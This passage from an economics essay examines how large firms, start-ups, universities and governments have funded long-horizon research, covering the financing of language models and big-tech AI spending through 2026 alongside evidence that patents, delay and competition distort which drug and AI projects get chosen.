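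Companies also did some of the early work. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's team built networks that read handwritten cheques. But by the early 2000s most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from governments, began funding a small group around Hinton. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained their network for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their three-person company the next year.

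Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal made two of the advances most closely related to today's chatbots. They published a neural language model in 2003 and introduced attention in 2014, a technique that lets a translation program give more weight to the source words most relevant to the next word it produces.

No venture capital fund could have waited from 1986 to 2012, but universities could, partly because the research cost little each year. A long wait is much easier to pay for when it doesn't require billions.

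### Google's design and OpenAI's product

Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google described the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time. A transformer uses attention to compare all the words in a passage at once, so developers can divide the training among many chips. The largest model in the paper took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight graphics chips.

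Almost any university could have afforded that machine. Google supplied a team of well-paid translation specialists, gave them time to try something new and let them publish it. It also supported DeepMind, the British AI laboratory it had bought in 2014, through years of heavy losses, including a loss of nearly £500 million in 2019. Both cases are evidence that a rich firm can pay for research far from any product.

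Google was much slower to release a chatbot. It had a capable one, Meena, by January 2020, but executives reportedly refused to let the public use it. Two of the researchers behind it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 to start their own company. Google's managers worried that wrong or offensive answers would damage its reputation, and a chatbot could also have taken advertising revenue from search (the replacement effect). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later, so a lack of money or technology had not caused the delay.

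OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but it received only about $130 million in donations. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, while DeepMind's total costs were about $442 million. OpenAI's leaders had concluded by then that they would need billions of dollars a year. In 2019 they set up a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

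Microsoft was in a hurry because it was behind Google in AI. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told colleagues in an email that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead. The email became public in a US antitrust case against Google. Microsoft also built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, which an ordinary investor could not have done. It invested another $2 billion by 2021 and reportedly agreed to $10 billion more in January 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success.

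Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022. Most of the 2022 money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency dealer later imprisoned for fraud, and his associates. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, and Amazon committed $8 billion between September 2023 and November 2024. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic by early 2025, but its shares carried no votes, so the investment did not give it control.

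The best evidence from large language models that rich firms' money matters comes from 2019 to 2022, when OpenAI needed billions of dollars and had very little revenue. Other investors might have provided the first $1 billion that Microsoft invested, since wealthy individuals put more than half a billion dollars into Anthropic before it had a product. But raising the money from them would probably have taken longer, and OpenAI would still have had to find someone else to build its supercomputer.

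### Why training became so expensive

The number of calculations needed to train a language model is roughly

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion pieces of text, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ calculations. A developer that makes both numbers ten times larger needs a hundred times as much computing.

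The same year, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing grows, by about 11% for each tenfold increase. This made it easier to raise money, because a developer could roughly forecast how well a larger model would predict text before anyone paid to train it, though not how much customers would pay for it.

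Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated what the computing for several models would have cost.

| Model | Year | Estimated cost of the final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Google) | 2017 | about $900 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | $4.3 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | $191 million |

These figures leave out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of answering users' questions. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Most of that went to research and experiments, and only a small part went to the final training runs of the models it released. A foundation or a rich university could have paid for GPT-3's final run, but very few could have paid for OpenAI's computing in 2024.

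### The bill in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that their spending for the whole year will be nearly three times what it was two years ago. Most of the money is for AI, though Amazon's figure also includes robots and satellites.

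| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow.

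Their existing businesses are not failing. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash in the year to September, 29% more than in the year before. But spending grew so fast that free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion in the previous year to −$42.4 billion. Most of the fall came after June. Free cash flow was $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (2026), and −$7.6 billion for the twelve months to June, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026).

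Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter equalled 121% of the cash from its operations. In its filing for the second quarter, Alphabet (2026) reported that its long-term debt had risen from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion in six months. In June it also raised $49.5 billion by selling new shares, including $10 billion to an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. It issued another $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares between July and September.

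Alphabet raised about $142 billion in nine months, although its capital expenditure exceeded its operating cash flow by only about $5 billion in that time. Some of the rest paid for two acquisitions, which cost $35 billion. Alphabet was also preparing for higher spending, since its plan implies capital expenditure of $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter of 2026.

Its contracts commit it to far more. The table compares the June filing with the September figures that Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

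| Alphabet's commitments | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $811.0 billion | $924.4 billion |
| Leases that have not yet begun | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Guarantees of other companies' payments | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion |

The purchase commitments are mainly for computing equipment but also cover energy and video rights. They are more than five times what Alphabet's operations brought in over the previous year. An AI-written 2026 summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界 puts the four companies' total future commitments at nearly $2.4 trillion at the end of June. Its figure for Alphabet, $902 billion, matches the company's filing.

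Reported profits overstate these companies' ability to pay. Alphabet's pre-tax profit from April to June was $138.8 billion, but $99.0 billion of it came from gains on shares in other companies. Most of those gains came from the rocket company SpaceX and a private company that Alphabet did not name, almost certainly Anthropic. Amazon recorded a similar gain of $53.4 billion that quarter, mainly on its stake in Anthropic. A company can't use such a gain to buy chips until it sells the shares or borrows against them.

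### Deep pockets when the cash runs short

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are losing the advantage of internal finance in AI, but they can still raise money cheaply. The dollar notes that Alphabet sold in early 2026 have an average interest rate of 4.80% and an average term of 15 years. Some of its sterling notes don't fall due until 2126. A start-up with one product could hardly get such terms.

Alphabet also uses its credit to help other companies borrow. When a builder wants a loan for a data centre that a young AI company will rent, the lender may worry that the tenant will fail before the loan is repaid. Alphabet can promise to make the payments if that happens, in return for the right to take over the lease. These guarantees, called backstops, last up to 15 years. Alphabet contributes its ability to absorb a loss, and it may never have to pay anything.

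Start-ups can also raise enormous sums once they have a product that sells. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had by then raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion. Alphabet had $242.5 billion in cash and short-term securities at the end of June, but $80 billion of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell. Without those shares, Alphabet had only about $31 billion more than Anthropic.

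Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Public investors were therefore willing to fund AI on a scale that once seemed to require the profits of a very large company, although Anthropic was itself very large by then.

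Anthropic still depends on other companies for computing. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it had before the listing. Amazon and Google are its largest shareholders and also its largest sources of revenue, according to PitchBook (2026). Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, although either side can leave with 90 days' notice.

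These arrangements reduce the protection that a large firm normally gets from having many projects. Alphabet owns part of an AI developer, sells computing to AI developers and guarantees data centres that other companies build. If demand for AI fell sharply, it could lose money on all three at once. The same Chinese summary cites a Financial Times report that the investment boom depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money.

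AI also competes with a firm's other long projects for cash. Meta has already slowed its virtual reality work to put AI first. Alphabet agreed in March 2026 to give up control of its internet provider GFiber for $1.5 billion in cash, a $2 billion loan note and just under half of a new company, though it may have had reasons other than funding AI. A company that looks rich enough to fund several long projects may not be able to do so once one of them uses all its spare cash.

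### How long is the wait now?

AI computing starts earning money soon after companies install it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an earnings call that the company is installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are taking up the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud sales rose by 39% in a year, to $46 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), though some of that came from selling Google's own AI chips outright.

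The equipment also has to pay for itself quickly. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on computing infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, which last from seven to 40. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and requires a 10% return. If they last n years, the yearly profit it needs from them, before subtracting their purchase price, is

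$1 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻ⁿ).

That comes to $230 million a year if the chips last six years, and $402 million if newer chips make them uncompetitive after three. Nobody can be sure which figure is closer to the truth. In 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five and gave the fast pace of AI development as one reason.

This kind of spending is more like TSMC's new factories than the early years of EUV or Waymo. It requires enormous amounts of money, but if it takes ten years to pay off, it has probably failed. There is still some delay. At the end of June, Alphabet was not yet using $122.8 billion of its property and equipment, about 38% of the total.

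Some of Alphabet's new leases run for 26 years, and it has agreements to buy energy until 2054. If demand falls, it could still be paying for buildings and power long after the first chips in those buildings are obsolete.

The wait for positive cash flow also differs between developers. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, five years after its founding. OpenAI reportedly told investors in 2025 that it expected to use more cash than it generated until about 2030, fifteen years after it was founded. OpenAI would count as a long-horizon project on that forecast. Anthropic might not, although its staff brought what they had learned at OpenAI.

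### Chinese models at a lower price

Chinese developers publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the frontier models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The open-weight models are good enough for American companies to sell access to them. In October 2026 Amazon reported adding Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 to its cloud service.

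*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the best-known figure for their cost. DeepSeek calculated that training the model took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. By the formula above, the training used about ten times as much computing as GPT-3's final run, for only about 30% more money. Chips had become cheaper to use, and DeepSeek had found more efficient methods. Its model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text.

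DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers only the final training, and excludes earlier research, experiments and salaries. DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021. A realistic total would be many times higher, but still small compared with what the leading American AI firms spend.

High-Flyer is rich but much smaller than Alphabet or Amazon. It funded DeepSeek with its own money for years, which is good evidence that internal finance matters and that a firm doesn't have to be that large to provide it. Other Chinese developers have closer ties to large companies. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University, took money from Alibaba, Tencent and local governments, and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

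All of them also benefited from earlier American work. They use the transformer and mostly trained their early models on Nvidia chips. Some may have used *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in attributing their success to copying. Knowledge has also flowed from China to the United States, because DeepSeek published many of its methods.

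At a 5% discount rate, waiting seven months reduces the value of a benefit by less than 3%. The world could have lost more than that without the American leaders, because Chinese developers would have had less to learn from and less proof that bigger models were worth the money. Their record shows that a much smaller organisation can follow closely, but we don't know how fast they would have advanced if nobody had been ahead of them.

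Large language models also did not need one dominant firm to lead their development. Two of the three companies with the strongest public models were start-ups that competed with Google from the beginning. These start-ups needed a few very rich suppliers of computing, but those suppliers competed to invest in them.

### What the money has bought

Large language models can now do work that very few people can. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude found the proof with some guidance from Alpöge, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities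 certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Anthropic may gain customers and prestige from the proof, but it can't charge mathematicians for using the theorem, so most of the benefit is a spillover. Customers and investors were already paying for Claude's development, so Anthropic didn't need to earn anything from the proof.

AI's effect on the wider economy is still small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the spending on data centres goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

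## How profit and private control select the projects

Defenders of large firms usually point to the long projects those firms paid for, while critics such as Acemoglu and Johnson are more interested in the projects the firms passed over. Companies compare projects by expected profit, and the most profitable project isn't always the one that would do the most good.

### When the better project loses

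A firm counts only the benefits it can charge for. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, give the example of an expensive trial to find out whether a certain pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. The answer could be very valuable, but no company would pay for the trial because anyone could use the result for free. They also cite estimates that drug companies, even with patents, capture only about 2% to 20% of the social value of their drugs. Capturing so little leads firms to do too little research, and because the share differs between projects, they also rank projects wrongly. A firm may choose a project that lets it keep 20% of the benefit over a more valuable one that lets it keep 2%.

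A firm also considers how a project would affect profits from its other products. A search company gains more than a newcomer would from a better way to target advertisements. A company that sells a treatment for late-stage cancer has less reason than a newcomer to develop a drug that prevents it, because the new drug would reduce sales of the treatment, which is known as the replacement effect. Neither effect depends much on how useful the new product is.

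Patents make delay worse for a firm than for everyone else. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they start clinical trials, so each year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales.

| | Late-stage drug | Prevention drug |
|---|---|---|
| Years until launch | 3 | 15 |
| Years of sales under patent | 17 | 5 |
| Yearly profit under patent | $150 million | $300 million |
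| Yearly benefit to society | $300 million | $600 million |
| Value today of all profits | $1.53 billion | $0.66 billion |
| Value today of all benefits | $5.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

These figures follow the method of Budish and colleagues with a 5% discount rate. They assume that both drugs work, that they stay useful forever, and that profit falls to zero when the patent expires. The prevention drug would do more good, but the company would lose money on it. The company keeps half of the yearly benefit from either drug while the patent lasts, so the delay alone explains why the drug that does more good is less profitable.

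Impatience makes this worse. At a 10% discount rate, the present value of the prevention drug's profits falls by more than half, to $0.30 billion, while that of the late-stage drug's profits falls by about a third. But patience alone doesn't solve the problem. In the table, the company uses the same discount rate as society and still turns the prevention drug down. A rich founder with most of the votes would face the same patent deadline as anyone else.

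If the 20-year patent term started at launch, the prevention drug would earn $1.9 billion and the late-stage drug $1.7 billion, so the company would choose the prevention drug, which does more good. American law already restores up to five years of patent time lost in trials. A full five-year extension would raise the prevention drug's profits to about $1.2 billion, which would make it worth developing, but the company would still prefer the late-stage drug.

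Defenders of markets reply that profit also shows whether customers want a product. A company that misjudges them loses money, whereas a government agency may never find out that nobody wanted its project. This argument is good when the buyer gets most of the benefit and can judge the product, but weaker when other people benefit or when those who need the product have little money. For example, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* (2018) reports that funders of clinical trials showed little interest in treating cancer in African countries.

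### Delay and cancer research

Budish and colleagues looked for the effect of delay in cancer trials. Companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, which takes more time if the patients would live for years without the drug. Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 illustrate the difference. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, funded a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had spread through the body. The National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, funded an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer had not spread.

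To see whether this was typical, Budish and colleagues matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with the survival rates of eligible patients.

| Aim of the trials | Patients alive after five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | not measured, but few | over 17,000 |
| Treat cancer that has spread widely | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | about 50% | about 10,000 |
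| Treat cancer that has not spread | about 70% | about 6,000 |
| Prevent cancer | not applicable | about 500 |

They then divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer. Groups with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher typically had about 9% fewer trials. The pattern remained when they adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and when they compared different stages of the same cancer.

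*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict this finding. It reports that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of these tend to live longer than those with stomach or liver cancer. But breast and prostate cancer are also very common, so drugs for them have more potential customers. Comparing stages of the same cancer, as Budish and colleagues did, is a better test.

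A more serious worry is that early cancers may be harder to study, or that patients may want new treatments for them less urgently. Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to separate the effect of delay from these explanations. Blood and bone marrow tests can show whether a leukaemia treatment is working, and regulators accept these measures, called surrogate endpoints, without waiting to see how long patients live. Companies used surrogate endpoints for 92% of the approved blood cancer drugs in the study's sample and 53% of those for other cancers.

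If delay discourages research, this shortcut should lead to more trials for blood cancers, especially for the patients who live longest. Blood cancers had roughly twice as many trials as other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number didn't fall as survival improved. For patients with very poor survival, where the shortcut saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This makes it less likely that blood cancers had more trials overall just because they are easier to study. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the delay by a year raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

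Everyone would rather have a treatment sooner, so this doesn't prove that companies choose badly. Budish and colleagues therefore compared public and private funders. When survival was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted longer than 20 years and had a known sponsor, but about half of all trials in the data had no sponsor listed. Public funders may also have taken on long trials because companies were avoiding them, so their choices aren't a perfect guide to what is best for society.

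The study also looked at all six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer. Each approval had relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

To estimate the years of life lost to delay, Budish and colleagues compared how much survival had improved between 1973 and 2003 for blood cancers and for other cancers. They calculated that if delays for the other cancers had been as short as those for blood cancers, five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about 1.07 years of life per patient. Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 therefore lost around 890,000 years of life in total. At $100,000 a year, the loss is worth $89 billion, although the margin of error runs from $7 billion to $172 billion.

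The 890,000 figure measures what faster trials would have achieved, not the harm done by private funding. Faster trials would have helped patients even if every funder had been public. Budish and colleagues also can't tell how much of the distortion comes from impatient companies and how much from patents. This matters for the dispute about large firms because a rich and patient owner could remove only the impatience.

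Allowing more surrogate endpoints would shorten trials, but a bad surrogate can misdirect research. *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care* (2015) warns that tumour shrinkage, for example, doesn't reliably predict whether a drug will help patients. *Cancer medicines* (2024) argues that companies now set the research agenda and favour whichever endpoint gets a drug to market fastest, whether or not it is valid. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* (2022) found that industry funded 75% of the published trials for those cancers. Two thirds of the trials were in palliative care, and only a third used overall survival as the main measure of success.

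Finding a good surrogate is itself a long project, and no single company has much reason to fund it because its rivals could use the result. The US government paid for the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Drug companies could then test new medicines by measuring their effect on blood pressure and cholesterol instead of waiting for heart attacks.

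### Racing to the easier invention

Competition between researchers can also push them towards the wrong project. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) identifies two ways this happens in theory. Firms race to make easy inventions before their rivals do, even if harder ones would be more valuable. They also take on difficult inventions when they can keep an unusually large part of the benefit.

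*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses a vaccine and a drug for the same disease to illustrate the race. The vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, and the drug is worth 6 if it comes first. Whichever comes second loses half its value, because fewer people need it. Developing the vaccine first therefore creates a total value of 13 (10 + 3), while developing the drug first creates 11 (6 + 5).

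Suppose a firm has about a 10% chance each year of inventing the vaccine, or a 20% chance of inventing the drug. A firm with no rivals expects to make both inventions, so it cares about their total value and starts with the vaccine. A firm with nine equal rivals has only a one-in-ten chance of making the second invention, so it cares mostly about making the first. For that firm, a year's work on the drug is worth 1.2 (20% of 6), compared with 1.0 (10% of 10) for the vaccine. With a 5% discount rate, the model's formulas imply that if three or more firms were all working on the vaccine, each would gain by switching to the drug. This happens even though inventors in the model capture the full value of their inventions.

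Bryan and colleagues applied a fuller version of the model to projects that companies started in the first half of 2020 to fight Covid-19. They estimate that in the best allocation, 74% more firms would have worked on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap arose because companies couldn't capture a vaccine's full benefit, and some arose from racing. These figures depend on the model, since nobody observed the best allocation.

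Racing is a real argument for market concentration, because a firm without rivals has no reason to choose an easier project just to finish first. But there are other solutions. Bryan and colleagues suggest letting competitors form joint research ventures, as the chipmakers did for EUV, and promising in advance to buy the more valuable invention. They also point out that a large nonprofit could push companies further towards quick projects by adding another rival to the race.

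In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model (*On the Direction of Innovation*, 2021), competing researchers put too much effort into the areas with the highest returns and tackle good problems too soon. They crowd into these areas even when the problems that pay best are also the ones most worth solving.

Sometimes a firm's profit comes mainly from taking a rival's customers. In *Innovation*, Bryan and Williams (2021) describe a new heart drug that captures nearly the whole market and earns its maker large profits, though it is only slightly better for patients than existing drugs. But they conclude from the evidence that research in general has much higher social returns than private returns. One study they cite puts social returns at no less than double private returns.

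Small firms have this problem too. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) studies innovators with less than 1% of their market. These firms usually charge lower markups than their larger rivals, so their prices are closer to their costs. When they win customers, they draw production away from goods with high markups, which the economy already makes too little of. When firms compete on quantity, this shift causes a loss of about 16 cents for each dollar of private return. If other firms learned nothing from the small innovators' research, practically all of their research spending would cost society more than it returned. Small firms' research therefore also depends on spillovers for its social value, and breaking up a large company wouldn't automatically lead to better projects being chosen.

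Correcting the choice of projects is harder than increasing the amount of research. Patents and prizes reward inventions that exist, but Bryan and Lemus show that a policy that corrected the direction of research would also have to account for inventions that people could have made but didn't. A regulator would rarely have that information.

### Markups, pollution and momentum

*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models an economy with two technologies that do similar jobs, such as petrol and electric cars. Scientists work on whichever technology will earn them more. Their earnings depend on the size of the market, the prices of other inputs and the markup the inventor can charge.

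Two of these incentives can lead scientists to the wrong technology. If nobody pays for the damage from petrol cars' pollution, improving those cars is too profitable compared with their value to society. Scientists will also do too much work on products with high markups. Acemoglu's example is Yervoy, a skin cancer drug that cost $120,000 for four doses when it went on sale in 2011 and extended life by about four months. Acemoglu finds that treatments for existing illness tend to have higher markups than prevention.

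An early lead can make the distortion larger. In the model, the number of new ideas in a field is

N = η × S^(1 ÷ (1 − δ)),

where S is the number of scientists, η is their basic productivity and δ measures how much they benefit from one another's work. If δ is zero, twice as many scientists produce twice as many ideas. If δ is 0.5, they produce four times as many. Each scientist ignores this effect on colleagues when choosing a field. Over time, past advances in a field make further advances there easier, so a technology that gets ahead for a bad reason may stay ahead.

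Acemoglu combined this model with data on automation, health care and energy, and found that the distortions could be substantial in all three. He calls the evidence suggestive, partly because he had only rough estimates of the markups and the wider harm to society. He also describes distortions he didn't try to measure, such as fashions among researchers. For example, he thinks the prestige of matching human performance in AI encourages the focus on replacing workers that he and Johnson criticise.

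His conclusion is surprisingly favourable to private companies. He assumes that competing firms and scientists are better than governments at trying new methods, and he doesn't want officials to choose which projects to back. A government that taxed pollution would change which projects were profitable without judging any of them. The tax would work on large and small firms alike, since both respond to the same prices.

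Public funders also sometimes choose badly. Acemoglu cites evidence that the US Defense Department's traditional research contracts became less effective over time, while contracts that left the topic more open produced more successful innovations. He and two colleagues found that top-down incentives for academics in China had significantly distorted the direction of their research. A ministry can favour its own priorities as strongly as a company favours its existing products, and may face less pressure to stop a failing project.

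### Which AI questions companies pay for

Companies took over much of AI research before chatbots became popular. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs who took industry jobs rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. In 2021 American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, about as much as Alphabet spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

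These figures show who had the people and computers, but not whether companies changed the questions researchers asked. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI papers from companies and universities. They found that the variety of topics across the field had stopped growing, and that papers involving companies covered a narrower range than purely academic ones. Company researchers worked more on deep learning, which uses large neural networks and needs a lot of data and computing. They worked less on other methods, the social effects of AI and uses in health.

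The companies' bet on deep learning looks very good in hindsight, since it led to today's language models. They may have concentrated on it because it was the most promising method, and not only because it suited firms with big data centres. We still don't know what the neglected work would have produced.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and uses their acknowledgements to identify who funded them. The share with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The main comparisons cover 2018 to 2022.

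| | Industry-funded | Other funding | No funding listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median citations per paper | 86 | 44 | 10 |
| Average age of the work cited | 4.79 years | 4.92 years | 5.03 years |
| Citations going to the ten most-cited fields | 77% | 75% | 72% |

Industry-funded papers attract more attention. The study also reports that 12% of them had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. But it calculates these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers, which tends to favour smaller groups, so the medians are a fairer comparison. (An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each.)

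Defenders of industry research can argue that these citations show other scientists find the work useful. Some of the most cited papers describe free tools such as PyTorch, Meta's software for building neural networks. But a paper may also be cited because the company is famous or because few others can afford the experiment. Citations measure the influence of the research companies chose to do, so they can't be used to judge whether another choice would have been better.

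The other differences are small. Industry-funded papers cite work that is on average about three months newer than papers with no listed funding do. The study's title refers to "greater insularity" because industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average paper cited them. The other two groups favoured their own papers even more, so this is weak evidence that industry money has made research insular.

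Company employees may not list their employer as a funder in the acknowledgements, so some papers in the last column may be company research. The data omit NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, and end in 2022. Companies have since released major models with only a technical report on their own websites, so it is now harder to tell from conference papers what companies study.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025 by six American universities and five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on testing models and getting them to behave as intended before release. They paid less attention to what happens after release, leaving gaps in research on areas such as medical and financial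 advice, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

This is roughly what one would expect if profit affects which questions companies study. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so its developer has a good reason to study the problem. Research showing that a product is addictive or infringes copyright could drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. But company researchers may also study models before release because nobody else can, and they may do other work that they don't publish. The companies also have most of the data on how people use their products, so outsiders can't easily fill the gaps.

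### Buying a rival's project to end it

A company can influence research outside its own laboratories by buying the firms that do it. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma studied more than 16,000 drug projects to see how often buyers shut down a potential competitor. Drugs bought by companies that already sold a similar product were about 23% less likely to continue in development than drugs bought by other companies.

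The three economists found little evidence that buyers closed projects because they wanted only the scientists or the technology. The drop was larger where the buyer faced little competition and where its own drug still had many years of patent protection, which is when a new rival would have cost it most. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a future competitor.

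If that is right, more than nine in ten acquisitions had some other purpose. Many buyers keep a project going that would otherwise have run out of money, as Amazon did with Zoox. The hope of selling to a large company also encourages investors to fund start-ups, so banning such deals could reduce the number of new projects. Regulators would do better to focus on purchases of close competitors, including deals too small to require reporting.

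The estimate covers drugs, where researchers can follow each project through public trial records. They can't extend it to software, where a buyer may absorb a start-up's product into its own and leave no clear record of whether the project ended. Companies can also shelve their own inventions, as AT&T did with some from Bell Labs.

### Who can use and check the results

Companies sometimes make the results of their research public. AlphaFold, a program from Alphabet's DeepMind that predicts protein structures, is a good example. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out a single shape in a laboratory can take years. DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and by the next year it had put more than 200 million predicted structures in a free public database. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.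 *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes this as a disorienting moment for universities, because a company had funded and carried out the prize-winning research.

DeepMind shared AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with possible drugs, less freely. In May 2024 it published a paper without the code and offered a website that limited the number of predictions and banned commercial use. After scientists protested, it released the code that November, for non-commercial use only. Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses this technology to develop drugs, so it had more to lose by sharing AlphaFold 3 than the earlier version.

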